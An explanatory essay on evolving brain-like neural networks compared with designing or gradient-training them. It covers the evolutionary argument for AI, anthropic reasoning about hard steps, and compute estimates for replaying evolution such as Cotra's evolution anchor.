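# Building brain-like neural networks by artificial evolution, compared with designing intelligence directly

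## What is evolved, and what the alternatives are

Neuroevolution is the use of an evolutionary algorithm to build artificial neural networks. A program makes many networks, tests them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Engineers use the method to control robots and game characters and to search for network designs. Scientists also evolve networks to learn why nervous systems have the structure they have, and *Neuroevolution insights into biological neural computation* (Miikkulainen, 2025) reviews this work.

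Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* reported in 2019 that some researchers want AI to imitate nature's methods, because evolution is the only process that has ever produced human intelligence. They would evolve brain-like networks first and find out afterwards how the networks work. Other researchers would work out how intelligence operates and build it, or design a network and train it.

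### Neurons and networks

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. With two inputs, the neuron computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

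where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, b the bias and f the activation function. Without f, a stack of neurons could do no more than a single weighted sum can.

A network joins neurons so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others. In a feedforward network the signal runs one way, from an input layer through hidden layers to an output layer. A recurrent network has connections that lead back, so its state at time t depends on its state at the previous step, which gives it a memory of what came before. The textbook chapter *The Basics* writes this as hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b), where h is the state of the hidden neurons and W and U are tables of weights.

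### The evolutionary loop

Each candidate network has a genome, the data from which a program builds it. In the simplest case the genome is the list of weights and nothing else. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The program fills a population with genomes, usually random ones.
2. It builds each network, runs it on the task and gives it a score, the fitness.
3. It selects the genomes that will reproduce, favouring high scores.
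4. It makes new genomes by crossover, taking some entries from one parent and the rest from another. Some algorithms skip this step.
5. It mutates the new genomes by changing some entries at random.
6. It puts the children in the place of poor scorers and returns to step 2, until some network is good enough or a set number of generations has passed.

The most complete account of the field is the textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025) by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen. Its introduction describes a population of 100 sets of weights. The program keeps the best 20 and replaces the other 80 with mutated recombinations of those 20.

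A smaller example, invented here so that readers can check it by hand, has a population of four simulated creatures. Each creature has one sensor for food and one for poison, and each sensor reads 1 or 0. Its brain is a single neuron with two weights, no bias and no activation function, so its output is w₁ × food + w₂ × poison. The creature approaches if the output is positive and retreats if it is negative. The correct output is +1 for food alone, −1 for poison alone and 0 for both together. Fitness is the negative of the sum of the three errors, so a perfect score is 0.

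| Network | w₁ | w₂ | Error, food | Error, poison | Error, both | Fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −3.2 | dropped |
| B | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −1.4 | parent |
| C | −0.4 | −0.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −2.8 | dropped |
| D | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1.6 | parent |

B and D survive and have two children. Child E takes w₁ from B and w₂ from D, which gives (0.8, −0.7). A random mutation then shifts w₂ by −0.1, so its final weights are (0.8, −0.8). Its errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and its fitness is −0.4. Child F takes the other two weights, (0.2, −0.3), and a mutation shifts w₁ by −0.3, giving (−0.1, −0.3). Its fitness is −2.2, worse than either parent.

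The new population is B, D, E and F. The average fitness has risen from −2.25 to −1.4 and the best from −1.4 to −0.4. In the next round the program would keep E and B. The program made random changes and compared scores, without any information about which weight needed changing or in which direction.

Keeping only the top scorers, as in this example, is called truncation selection. It tends to converge quickly but reduces variety. Other schemes leave more to chance. Tournament selection, for example, draws a few candidates at random and selects the best of them, so a mediocre network sometimes reproduces. This can matter a lot when the leading networks are at a local optimum, where every small change worsens the score even though better solutions exist further away.

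One branch of the family, evolution strategies, relies mainly on mutation and works on lists of real numbers to which it adds normally distributed noise. Some of these methods also make use of the losers. The chapter *The Basics* sets out natural evolution strategies, which treat the population as N samples z₁ … z_N from a probability distribution π with adjustable parameters θ. They estimate how to shift θ so as to raise the expected fitness J:

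∇J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ F(zᵢ) ∇ log π(zᵢ, θ)

Each sample shifts the distribution towards or away from itself by an amount that depends on its fitness F. Together, these shifts estimate a gradient from fitness scores alone, without backpropagation through the network. Evolution and gradient training are therefore less distinct than their names suggest.

These methods all use the same evolutionary loop but differ in what the genome encodes. In some, mutation can insert neurons and connections as well as change weights, so the wiring evolves too. In others, the genome holds a plasticity rule, which changes connections while the network is in use, or a developmental encoding, which is a set of rules for growing the network.

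### Evolution across generations, learning within a lifetime

A network with a plasticity rule changes on two timescales. Evolution changes genomes from one generation to the next, and learning changes a single network during its life. In most of these experiments, as in animals, what an individual learns does not pass into its genome.

*What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution* (Risi and colleagues) describes an early experiment that combined evolution with gradient descent. Nolfi, Elman and Parisi (1994) evolved simulated creatures that searched a grid for food. Each network received the angle and distance of the nearest item and chose whether to turn, step forward or do nothing. Its fitness was the number of items it found. Nobody knew the best action at each step, so the part of the network that chose actions could only evolve. Each network also had to predict what its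 sensors would read after its own action. The next reading supplied the correct answer, so gradient descent trained the prediction during the creature's life.

The program did not write the trained weights back into the genome. Even near generation 99, newborn creatures predicted badly and had to learn. Yet evolution found good foragers sooner when creatures could learn this way. Part of what evolved was a good starting point for learning.

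Biology appears to rely heavily on this division of labour. The human genome has about 24,000 genes, far too few to list the connections of a brain with tens of billions of neurons, and Risi and colleagues conclude that building such a brain requires learning. The genes can still supply an overall structure, a starting state and a bias towards learning certain things. Risi and colleagues' clearest example is language. Humans have an innate capacity for it but still have to learn a particular language in early childhood. In *The Emergence of Intelligence*, Keith Downing's research group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology treats development as a separate process from evolution and learning, and argues that anyone linking brain structure to function has to consider all three.

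"Evolution produced this behaviour" can mean either that the genome fixed the behaviour or that it produced a network that learned the behaviour from experience. The second is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, but it also requires a simulated environment that contains something worth learning.

### What makes a network brain-like

Biological plausibility is a matter of degree, and researchers judge it by several features.

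Most biological neurons communicate by spikes, brief pulses whose timing can carry information, whereas the neuron described above passes on a number. Brains also have many recurrent loops, and their signals take time to travel, a delay that abstract networks usually leave out. An animal must compensate for this delay to respond correctly to a moving object, and Risi and colleagues suggest that such compensation may be a foundation for prediction more generally.

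Plasticity in brains is local, meaning that a connection changes without needing information from elsewhere in the network. In Hebbian plasticity, the standard example, a connection strengthens when the two neurons it joins are highly active at once. Backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial networks, calculates an error at the output and carries it back through the whole network to work out each weight's share of that error. Risi and colleagues class Hebbian plasticity as an actual biological mechanism and backpropagation as an abstraction of one.

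Another feature is growth from a compact genome, which has too few genes to specify each connection separately. The last is the set of physical limits on a brain, which needs oxygen and nutrients, has to fit through the birth canal, and has limited space for long connections. Cognizant's *How Neuroevolution Reveals the Origins of Neural Circuit Design* (2025) attributes the structure of biological circuits to trade-offs between efficiency, connectivity and robustness, and contrasts them with artificial networks, which engineers give a fixed architecture.

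A network can have any of these features without the others, because they belong to different parts of the system. Spikes are a property of the neuron model, and loops are a property of the wiring. Plasticity concerns how weights change, growth concerns the genome, and penalties are part of the selection criterion. Experiments combine these features freely. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001) evolved fully recurrent networks whose neurons were either on or off. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) penalized long wiring in networks without loops. The foraging creatures of 1994 learned during their lives, but by gradient descent.

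No one knows which of these features intelligence requires, if any. Each one adds to the work of simulation or to what evolution must get right, so experimenters have reason to leave some out. An evolved network need not be brain-like, since evolution can produce a feedforward network with fixed weights that hardly resembles a brain. Brain-like circuits can also be designed by hand, and modellers have built circuits for lamprey swimming both that way and by evolution.

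### Three routes to an intelligent machine

Direct design means building a system from a theory of how its parts produce intelligent behaviour. The designer writes the rules of reasoning, or gives each component of a robot's controller a known job. Harvey and Husbands, who worked on evolutionary robotics at the University of Sussex, expected that developing such a theory in advance would become too difficult as control systems grew more complex.

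In gradient training, people design the network and a measure of its error or reward, and an algorithm sets the weights. In network B from the worked example, a small increase in w₁ leaves the total error unchanged, because the error falls for food alone but rises equally when food and poison appear together. Lowering w₂ by 0.1 cuts the error by 0.2. Gradient training calculates these slopes and lowers w₂, using one network instead of evolution's population. Backpropagation calculates the slopes for every weight of a large network at once, which is the main reason it is efficient. But the calculation works only if the neurons and the objective have usable slopes, while evolution needs only a way to compare candidates.

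This route takes substantial design work. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* lists several building blocks that researchers found by trial and error, each to overcome a limitation of earlier networks. Convolutional networks, for instance, reduced the number of connections that computer vision needed. The transformer, which lets a network weigh every part of a text against every other part, is a later example.

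Today's leading AI systems come from gradient training, which a choice between evolution and design leaves out. Large language models are transformers that learn, by gradient descent, to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers had used that task to demonstrate neural networks for decades, and according to Risi and colleagues, the surprise was how much general knowledge appeared once data and computing power had grown about a millionfold. The models acquired that knowledge through training, without anyone writing it into the weights by hand or a population of competing genomes evolving it.

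The remaining route, evolution, uses variation and selection instead of following a gradient, and can extend the search to the wiring and the learning rule. People still have to choose the kind of neuron, the genome format, the simulated body and world, and the selection criterion, and each choice limits what can evolve. Risi and colleagues suggest combining the routes by evolving a network's wiring and training its weights with backpropagation wherever the objective allows it.

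### What the evidence has to answer

Three questions run through the whole dispute, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Can an evolutionary algorithm, with the computing power that people can afford, produce brain-like networks whose behaviour deserves to count as intelligent? Natural evolution has done so at least once, but experiments have to show that an evolutionary process people can run can do it too.

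An evolved network might not explain intelligence, even though it can be inspected in ways no brain can. An experimenter can record every neuron, delete any connection and run the same life again. But language models are just as open, and according to Risi and colleagues, researchers have yet to work out how scaling them up produced their abilities. An evolved intelligence might also work unlike ours. Jeff Clune, then a researcher at Uber AI Labs, told Quanta Magazine that open-ended search might yield a variety of alien intelligences, which he thought could teach us a lot about intelligence in general. That would be valuable, but it would not be the same as explaining the human brain.

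Evolution can be compared with the other routes on computation and control. Miikkulainen named computation as one of neuroevolution's biggest drawbacks in the same article, because a network in training gradually improves, while random changes to its weights can make it worse before it gets better. Direct design clearly offers more control wherever it works at all, because the designer knows what each part is for. Evolution and gradient training are more alike in this respect, since in both, people specify what to reward and then have to find out what else the resulting network does.

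## The argument from natural evolution, and the computation it would take to repeat it

Natural evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of how intelligence works, and several writers have concluded that engineers should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this in 1976 by comparing intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and animals likewise show that a physical system can be intelligent.

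Moravec later added a timetable, in an essay that the online magazine Edge published around 2000. He wrote that the largest nervous systems on Earth had doubled in mass about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms half a billion years ago. That is about 33 doublings, enough to grow from a fraction of a microgram to several kilograms. He thought machines were growing more complex about 10 million times as fast, so he expected computers with humanlike power in about thirty years. He also expected builders to develop robot minds in stages like those of vertebrate evolution, and wrote that where their insight failed, "Darwinian trial and error will suffice". He meant commercial selection, in which the robots that sold well would lead to the next models, rather than a simulation of evolution.

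In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which doesn't specify how people would do it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two quite different readings of that premise and gives a separate argument for each.

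### Two versions of the argument

Their argument from problem difficulty has four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

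Evolving intelligence is "non-hard" if a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, so that intelligence arises on most planets with life. It is hard if workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the hard case with intelligence evolving on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

The third step compares human search with evolutionary search. Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people achieved more easily than evolution could. People have theories and can plan ahead, while evolution tries random changes close to what already exists, though with vastly more trials. If human search is better, evolution's success puts an upper limit on how difficult the problem can be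 for people. But the evolutionary argument provides no evidence that human search is better. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough faith in AI researchers would not need the evolutionary argument at all, since such researchers might solve even problems that blind evolution could not. The progress of gradient training since 2012 supports such faith, but it is evidence about engineers and would count for just as much if nobody knew how humans came about.

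The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two steps and replaces the others with a claim about hardware. According to this argument, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much optimisation as natural selection carried out in producing humans. Running evolutionary algorithms on them would then produce systems with human-level intelligence.

Only the second version is a reason to evolve AI, because someone can accept the first and still think that evolution is the worst available way to build it. The second version also depends on how much computation it would take to replay evolution. People can try to estimate this, but any such estimate assumes that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence.

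### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both versions need step 2. The obvious evidence for it, that intelligence evolved on Earth, is subject to an observation selection effect, because every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution produced it, whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

Shulman illustrates the oddity with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, Earth would probably have none, and people would still be here to notice that it was missing. Finding it is therefore some evidence that it evolves fairly easily. Finding intelligence here does not support the same inference, because nobody could notice that it was missing from their own planet.

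How far this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom introduce with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. Suppose you are one of these people, you know this setup, and you then see that your room number is from 1 to 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

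Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads, but only 1 per cent are if it lands tails. Being in one of those rooms is therefore 100 times as likely on heads, so learning that you are in one raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 100/101.

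Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you see the room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the room number then shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

SSA and SIA give very different answers about whether intelligence is hard to evolve. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet in both the hard and the non-hard case. The observation is equally probable in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds. Under SIA, the odds of the non-hard case rise by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because observers like us would exist on that many times more planets. No plausible biological evidence could outweigh this. Even if everything else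 favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet heavily against it.

SIA makes the evolution of intelligence look easy only up to a point. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose very quickly and everywhere, few observers would be in that position. SIA is therefore compatible with evolution being moderately difficult, even some orders of magnitude (factors of ten) harder than one success per solar system.

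A proponent of the evolutionary argument who accepts SIA needs little further argument. But SIA has an implication that is hard to accept, which is that anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom say that defenders of SIA who accept this implication elsewhere may accept it here too, and that people who want their views about evolution to depend more on evidence have to look at the biological record. That seems right, since an argument that reaches a conclusion about nervous systems with almost no evidence about them is a poor basis for a research programme.

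### What the biological record can still show

The selection effect guarantees that each step towards us happened once, in our own line of descent, but not that anything happened twice. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, is therefore still evidence under SSA.

Octopuses are the most striking case because their last common ancestor with humans, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, and they have memory, communicate visually and use tools. Crows and ravens, which separated from our line about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago. If getting from a worm's nervous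 system to this level of intelligence took extraordinary luck, we would expect to find at most one such lineage on Earth.

Several gaps remain in this evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom are frank about them:

- These animals may have brains whose design does not extend to human-level thought, in the way that a chess program's methods do not extend to other tasks.
- All the lineages inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Nervous systems of this kind evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve.
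- The ancestor may have had some less visible advantage. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use opsin proteins and certain regulatory genes that were already present in a common ancestor.
- No other species has reached human level. This is less telling than it looks, because the first species to do so may take over the niche and prevent others from following.

The timing of evolution is a second source of evidence, starting with an argument against the non-hard view. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which is close to the length of the planet's habitable period. He put that period at about 10 billion years, and the more recent estimates that Shulman and Bostrom use shorten it to about 5.5 billion. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution to the lifetime of a star, so we would expect intelligence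 to typically take either far less time than the habitable period or far more. If it took far less, our late arrival would be strange, because most civilisations would appear early. If it took far more, most planets would stop being habitable before intelligence evolved, but the few exceptions would look much like Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably rare.

The same reasoning limits the number of lucky steps. A step is hard if it would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares the steps to a set of locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour, where you hear only about the successes. In those successes, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years look alike, because both opened within the hour. The hard locks also open at roughly even intervals, with a similar interval left at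 the end of the hour.

The chance of completing n hard steps in sequence within time t is proportional to tⁿ. People appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. Among planets that complete all the steps before their habitable period ends, the share that do so that early is therefore 0.8ⁿ. This is 80 per cent for one hard step, 21 per cent for seven (the figure that Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson) and about 1 per cent for twenty. If there were hundreds of hard steps, planets that completed them would almost always do so near the end of the habitable period. Shulman takes the plausible range to be zero to seven.

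This limit depends on the estimate of Earth's future. If some disaster would have ended complex life 100 million years from now, people arrived about 98 per cent of the way through the period when complex life was possible. Even with fifty hard steps, about a third of the planets that produce intelligent life would then do so as early as ours did. The model itself is also disputed. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) reports on recent research suggesting that the supposed hard steps may be less improbable than Carter's followers think, and that intelligent life may be more common than his argument implies.

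It matters for AI when the hard steps in evolution occurred. If they are hundreds of millions of years apart, it is very unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. An early hard step such as the origin of cells or multicellular life hardly matters to an engineer who already has computers. An early hard step in the nervous system, such as a brain layout that happened to scale well, would be more worrying. It might go unnoticed in the fossil record, and a simulation that began with the wrong kind of neuron would never include it.

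Later writers tried to estimate how much extra computation a replay of evolution would need if its success on Earth was lucky. Much of this work appeared on online forums, and Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects the main contributions. Ege Erdil argued that even if only one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation, a replay would need far less computation than simulating 10²⁰ planets, because a longer run raises the chance of success more than many parallel ones do. Under the tⁿ rule with six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 2⁶, or 64, while doubling the number of planets only doubles it. Making up for odds of one in 10²⁰ then takes a run about 2,000 times as long, since 2,000⁶ is close to 10²⁰. With twelve steps the factor is about 50, and with three it is about 5 million. Erdil put the correction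 for luck at no more than about six orders of magnitude, and at nothing if the abilities that matter all arose in the last 10 million years.

The calculation works only if running evolution for longer can make up for a lack of luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in a footnote where it cannot. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that cannot develop into a human-level brain, and that animals with this form then fill every niche where a better one might have started. Human-level brains would be rare, but the timing on planets where they did evolve would look normal. More time would not help the other planets. An experimenter whose simulation reached the same dead end would have to restart it, perhaps very often, or recognise the problem and intervene.

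Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports step 2 and that SSA gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support. The evolutionary record seems to count against extreme difficulty in getting from the first nervous systems to crow-like intelligence. It is much less informative about how hard it is to evolve neurons, or to get from crow-like to human intelligence.

### Estimating the cost of a replay

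If step 2 is true and one planet is enough, the next question is how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. Shulman and Bostrom begin by leaving most of evolution out. There are about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, and much of the history of life went into the chemistry of cells, which engineers can ignore because they have electricity. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Testing each candidate is usually the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation, and for intelligence the test plausibly includes running the candidate's brain while it develops and learns, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons.

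Insects make up most of the total. The world has about 10¹⁹ of them. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, which is a deliberately generous assumption, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans add very little, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

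The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A very simple model takes about 1,000 floating-point operations for each second of simulated time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of the cell membrane, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide the neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as the Hodgkin-Huxley model. A model that represents whole groups of neurons at once might take 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations per neuron than the simple one.

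Shulman and Bostrom then consider simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, which multiplies the required speed by 10⁹. Their result is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS).

The paper's lower figure, 10³¹, does not follow from its own factors. The least demanding model needs 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 operation per second for each neuron, and 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ is 10³⁴. Getting 10³¹ would require a thousand times fewer neurons, or a thousandth of the computation per neuron, and the paper gives no factor that would account for this. The upper figure does follow, since 10²⁵ × 1.2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ is about 10⁴⁴. The table shows the corrected figures, rounded to powers of ten. The last column multiplies these rounded rates by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷.

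| Neuron model | Operations per second, one neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOPS) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neuron | 10³ | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 10⁶ | 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵⁰ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

The total number of operations is a better figure for comparison than the speed, because the speed depends on an arbitrary deadline. A ten-year replay needs a tenth of the speed of a one-year replay, but the same number of operations. The printed low end of 10³¹ FLOPS would correspond to 3 × 10³⁸ operations over one year.

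The correction also fits better with what Shulman and Bostrom say about hardware. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and commodity computers were taking about 6.7 years to improve tenfold. They write that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. A century at that pace adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would bring the K computer's successor to 10³¹ FLOPS. That only just reaches the printed low end and is a thousand times short of the corrected 10³⁴. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and reaching 10⁴⁴ nearly 190.

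Joe Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance it would take more than 10²¹. Divided among roughly 10¹¹ neurons, these figures come to 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ operations per second per neuron. The lower figure is a little above the table's figure for a very simple neuron and would put a replay of evolution at about 3 × 10⁴⁵ operations. It may be too high for insects, since human neurons have unusually many connections. The upper figure matches the most demanding row, at the bottom of the table, which therefore looks very pessimistic.

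### The evolution anchor and present training runs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of when transformative AI would become affordable, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with six biological quantities, or anchors. The largest, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the calculation. About 10²¹ animals are alive at any time, each performs about as much computation as a nematode worm, 10⁴ operations per second, and this has gone on for about 10¹⁶ seconds:

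10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

This is very close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10⁴¹, even though Cotra's typical animal is a worm and theirs is a fly. In both estimates the living world performs 10²⁵ operations per second, and the threefold difference between the totals comes from rounding the length of time. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because Shulman and Bostrom get that figure only with the model that needs the least computation. With very simple neurons, their total is 3,000 times Cotra's.

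Ajeya Cotra treated the anchor as a soft upper limit and gave it a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast. When she released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that its quantitative estimates were still very much in flux.

AI training runs use far less computation than any of these totals. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which made it one of the largest runs with a public estimate. Cotra's anchor is 200 trillion times as large. Companies have probably trained larger models since then, but even if a run were a thousand times the size of Grok 4's, Cotra's anchor would still be 200 billion times as large.

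*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, credits the report with foreseeing the AI boom but judges its central forecast of human-level AI around the 2050s no longer plausible, because AI is likely to reach that level sooner. Gradient training has achieved a great deal with a minute fraction of the computation in the evolution anchor. This is consistent with treating the anchor as an upper limit, and it supports the argument from problem difficulty. It doesn't support the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because nobody obtained these results by repeating evolution.

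To avoid counting animals, Erdil started from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun and Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. He then allowed for the inefficiency of real physical systems and for the share of sunlight that plays no part in evolution, and arrived at 10⁴⁵ operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations, and of the human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. They regard the second figure as an upper limit, reasoning that the average living thing processes information less efficiently than a person.

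They also identify the approach's main weakness, which is that a computer can use far more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses. Earth's energy supply may therefore limit how much computation nature performed, but it does not limit the computation needed to simulate nature.

### The cost of bodies and worlds

The neuron counts all leave out the computation needed to simulate a body for the brain to act with and an environment for it to sense. Natural evolution did not have to simulate either.

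Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's anchor and suggested some existing simulations as points of comparison. Hardware that runs Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, and Ahuja and Schmidt use a figure of about 4 × 10¹³ for a simulation of Earth's atmosphere. Running either for a billion simulated years would take between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ operations, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

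But a single game of Minecraft cannot hold 10²¹ animals. If each animal needed its own world of that quality, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ operations, tens of millions of times the computation needed for the brains. For the world to need no more computation than the brains, each worm's body and surroundings would have to be simulated with at most 10⁴ operations per second. Sharing reduces the total, since many animals can live in one landscape and empty regions need little computation. Still, the total could lie almost anywhere between these two extremes.

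Greater realism soon makes the project impossible. One blogger, writing as Meandering Moose, proposed simulating molecules because evolution changes DNA. The estimate assumes 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to include other life and the environment, over 10¹⁶ seconds. At one operation per atom per second, the total is 10⁶⁰ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation is almost certainly too few, but they also doubt that every atom in every person mattered to the evolution of intelligence. Using the real world instead of a simulation would not solve the problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that robots would have to operate at the speed of ordinary physics, so important developments might take millions of years to repeat.

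Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. They noticed that once people shrink the world and its population, the estimate becomes a guess about what a different process might take, rather than one based on what evolution actually took.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a realistic environment is worth the extra computation. They expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving to work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. Researchers have already developed AI programs in very abstract settings, such as games and theorem-proving. Shulman and Bostrom's view is plausible, but it assumes that general intelligence does not depend on the richness of the environment in which it evolves, and no evolutionary experiment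 has yet produced general intelligence in any environment.

### How much an engineer could save

A deliberate search for intelligence should be more efficient than natural selection was. Natural selection favours intelligence only when its benefits outweigh its disadvantages, and often they do not. Large brains use energy and take a long time to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it can use what it has learned. Much selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An engineer could avoid many of these losses and could set the population a series of gradually harder tests, although finding tests that measure intelligence is itself a problem. Marius Hobbhahn went further and argued that evolutionary algorithms are such inefficient search methods that Cotra's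 anchor deserved a weight of only 3 per cent.

Shulman and Bostrom could find no basis for even a rough estimate of how much the required computation could be reduced. They write that, for all anyone knows, the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Whether the project is feasible depends on which of these is right. The replay with very simple neurons would take 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. Saving 5 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10³⁹, and saving 10 leaves 3 × 10³⁴, still tens of millions of times Grok 4's training run. Even with the smallest figure in the table, saving 10 orders leaves 3 × 10³¹, which is 60,000 times that run. Saving 25 orders would reduce the simple-neuron replay to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a good graphics card could perform within days. Shulman and Bostrom think it doubtful that savings will be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

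The largest of the three savings is hard to believe in that case, because the whole replay would take less computation than raising one of the individuals it was supposed to produce. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, running one human-level brain through a twenty-year childhood takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. A modest search, with 1,000 such candidates in each of 1,000 generations, would take about 6 × 10²⁹, more than a thousand times the computation used to train Grok 4, even without simulating an environment for them.

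Early generations could have smaller brains, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a test need not last a whole lifetime. If one simulated day were enough to judge each candidate, the same search would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within reach of present hardware. But a day is very little time to distinguish a brain that will learn to reason from one that will not, and a million candidates might be far too few in any case.

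## Arguments for searching and arguments for designing

Even a modest search for a human-level brain would take a lot of computation, so anyone who recommends one needs a reason to prefer it to ordinary engineering. Alan Turing described a mixture of search and design in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, rather than programming an adult mind. He didn't expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

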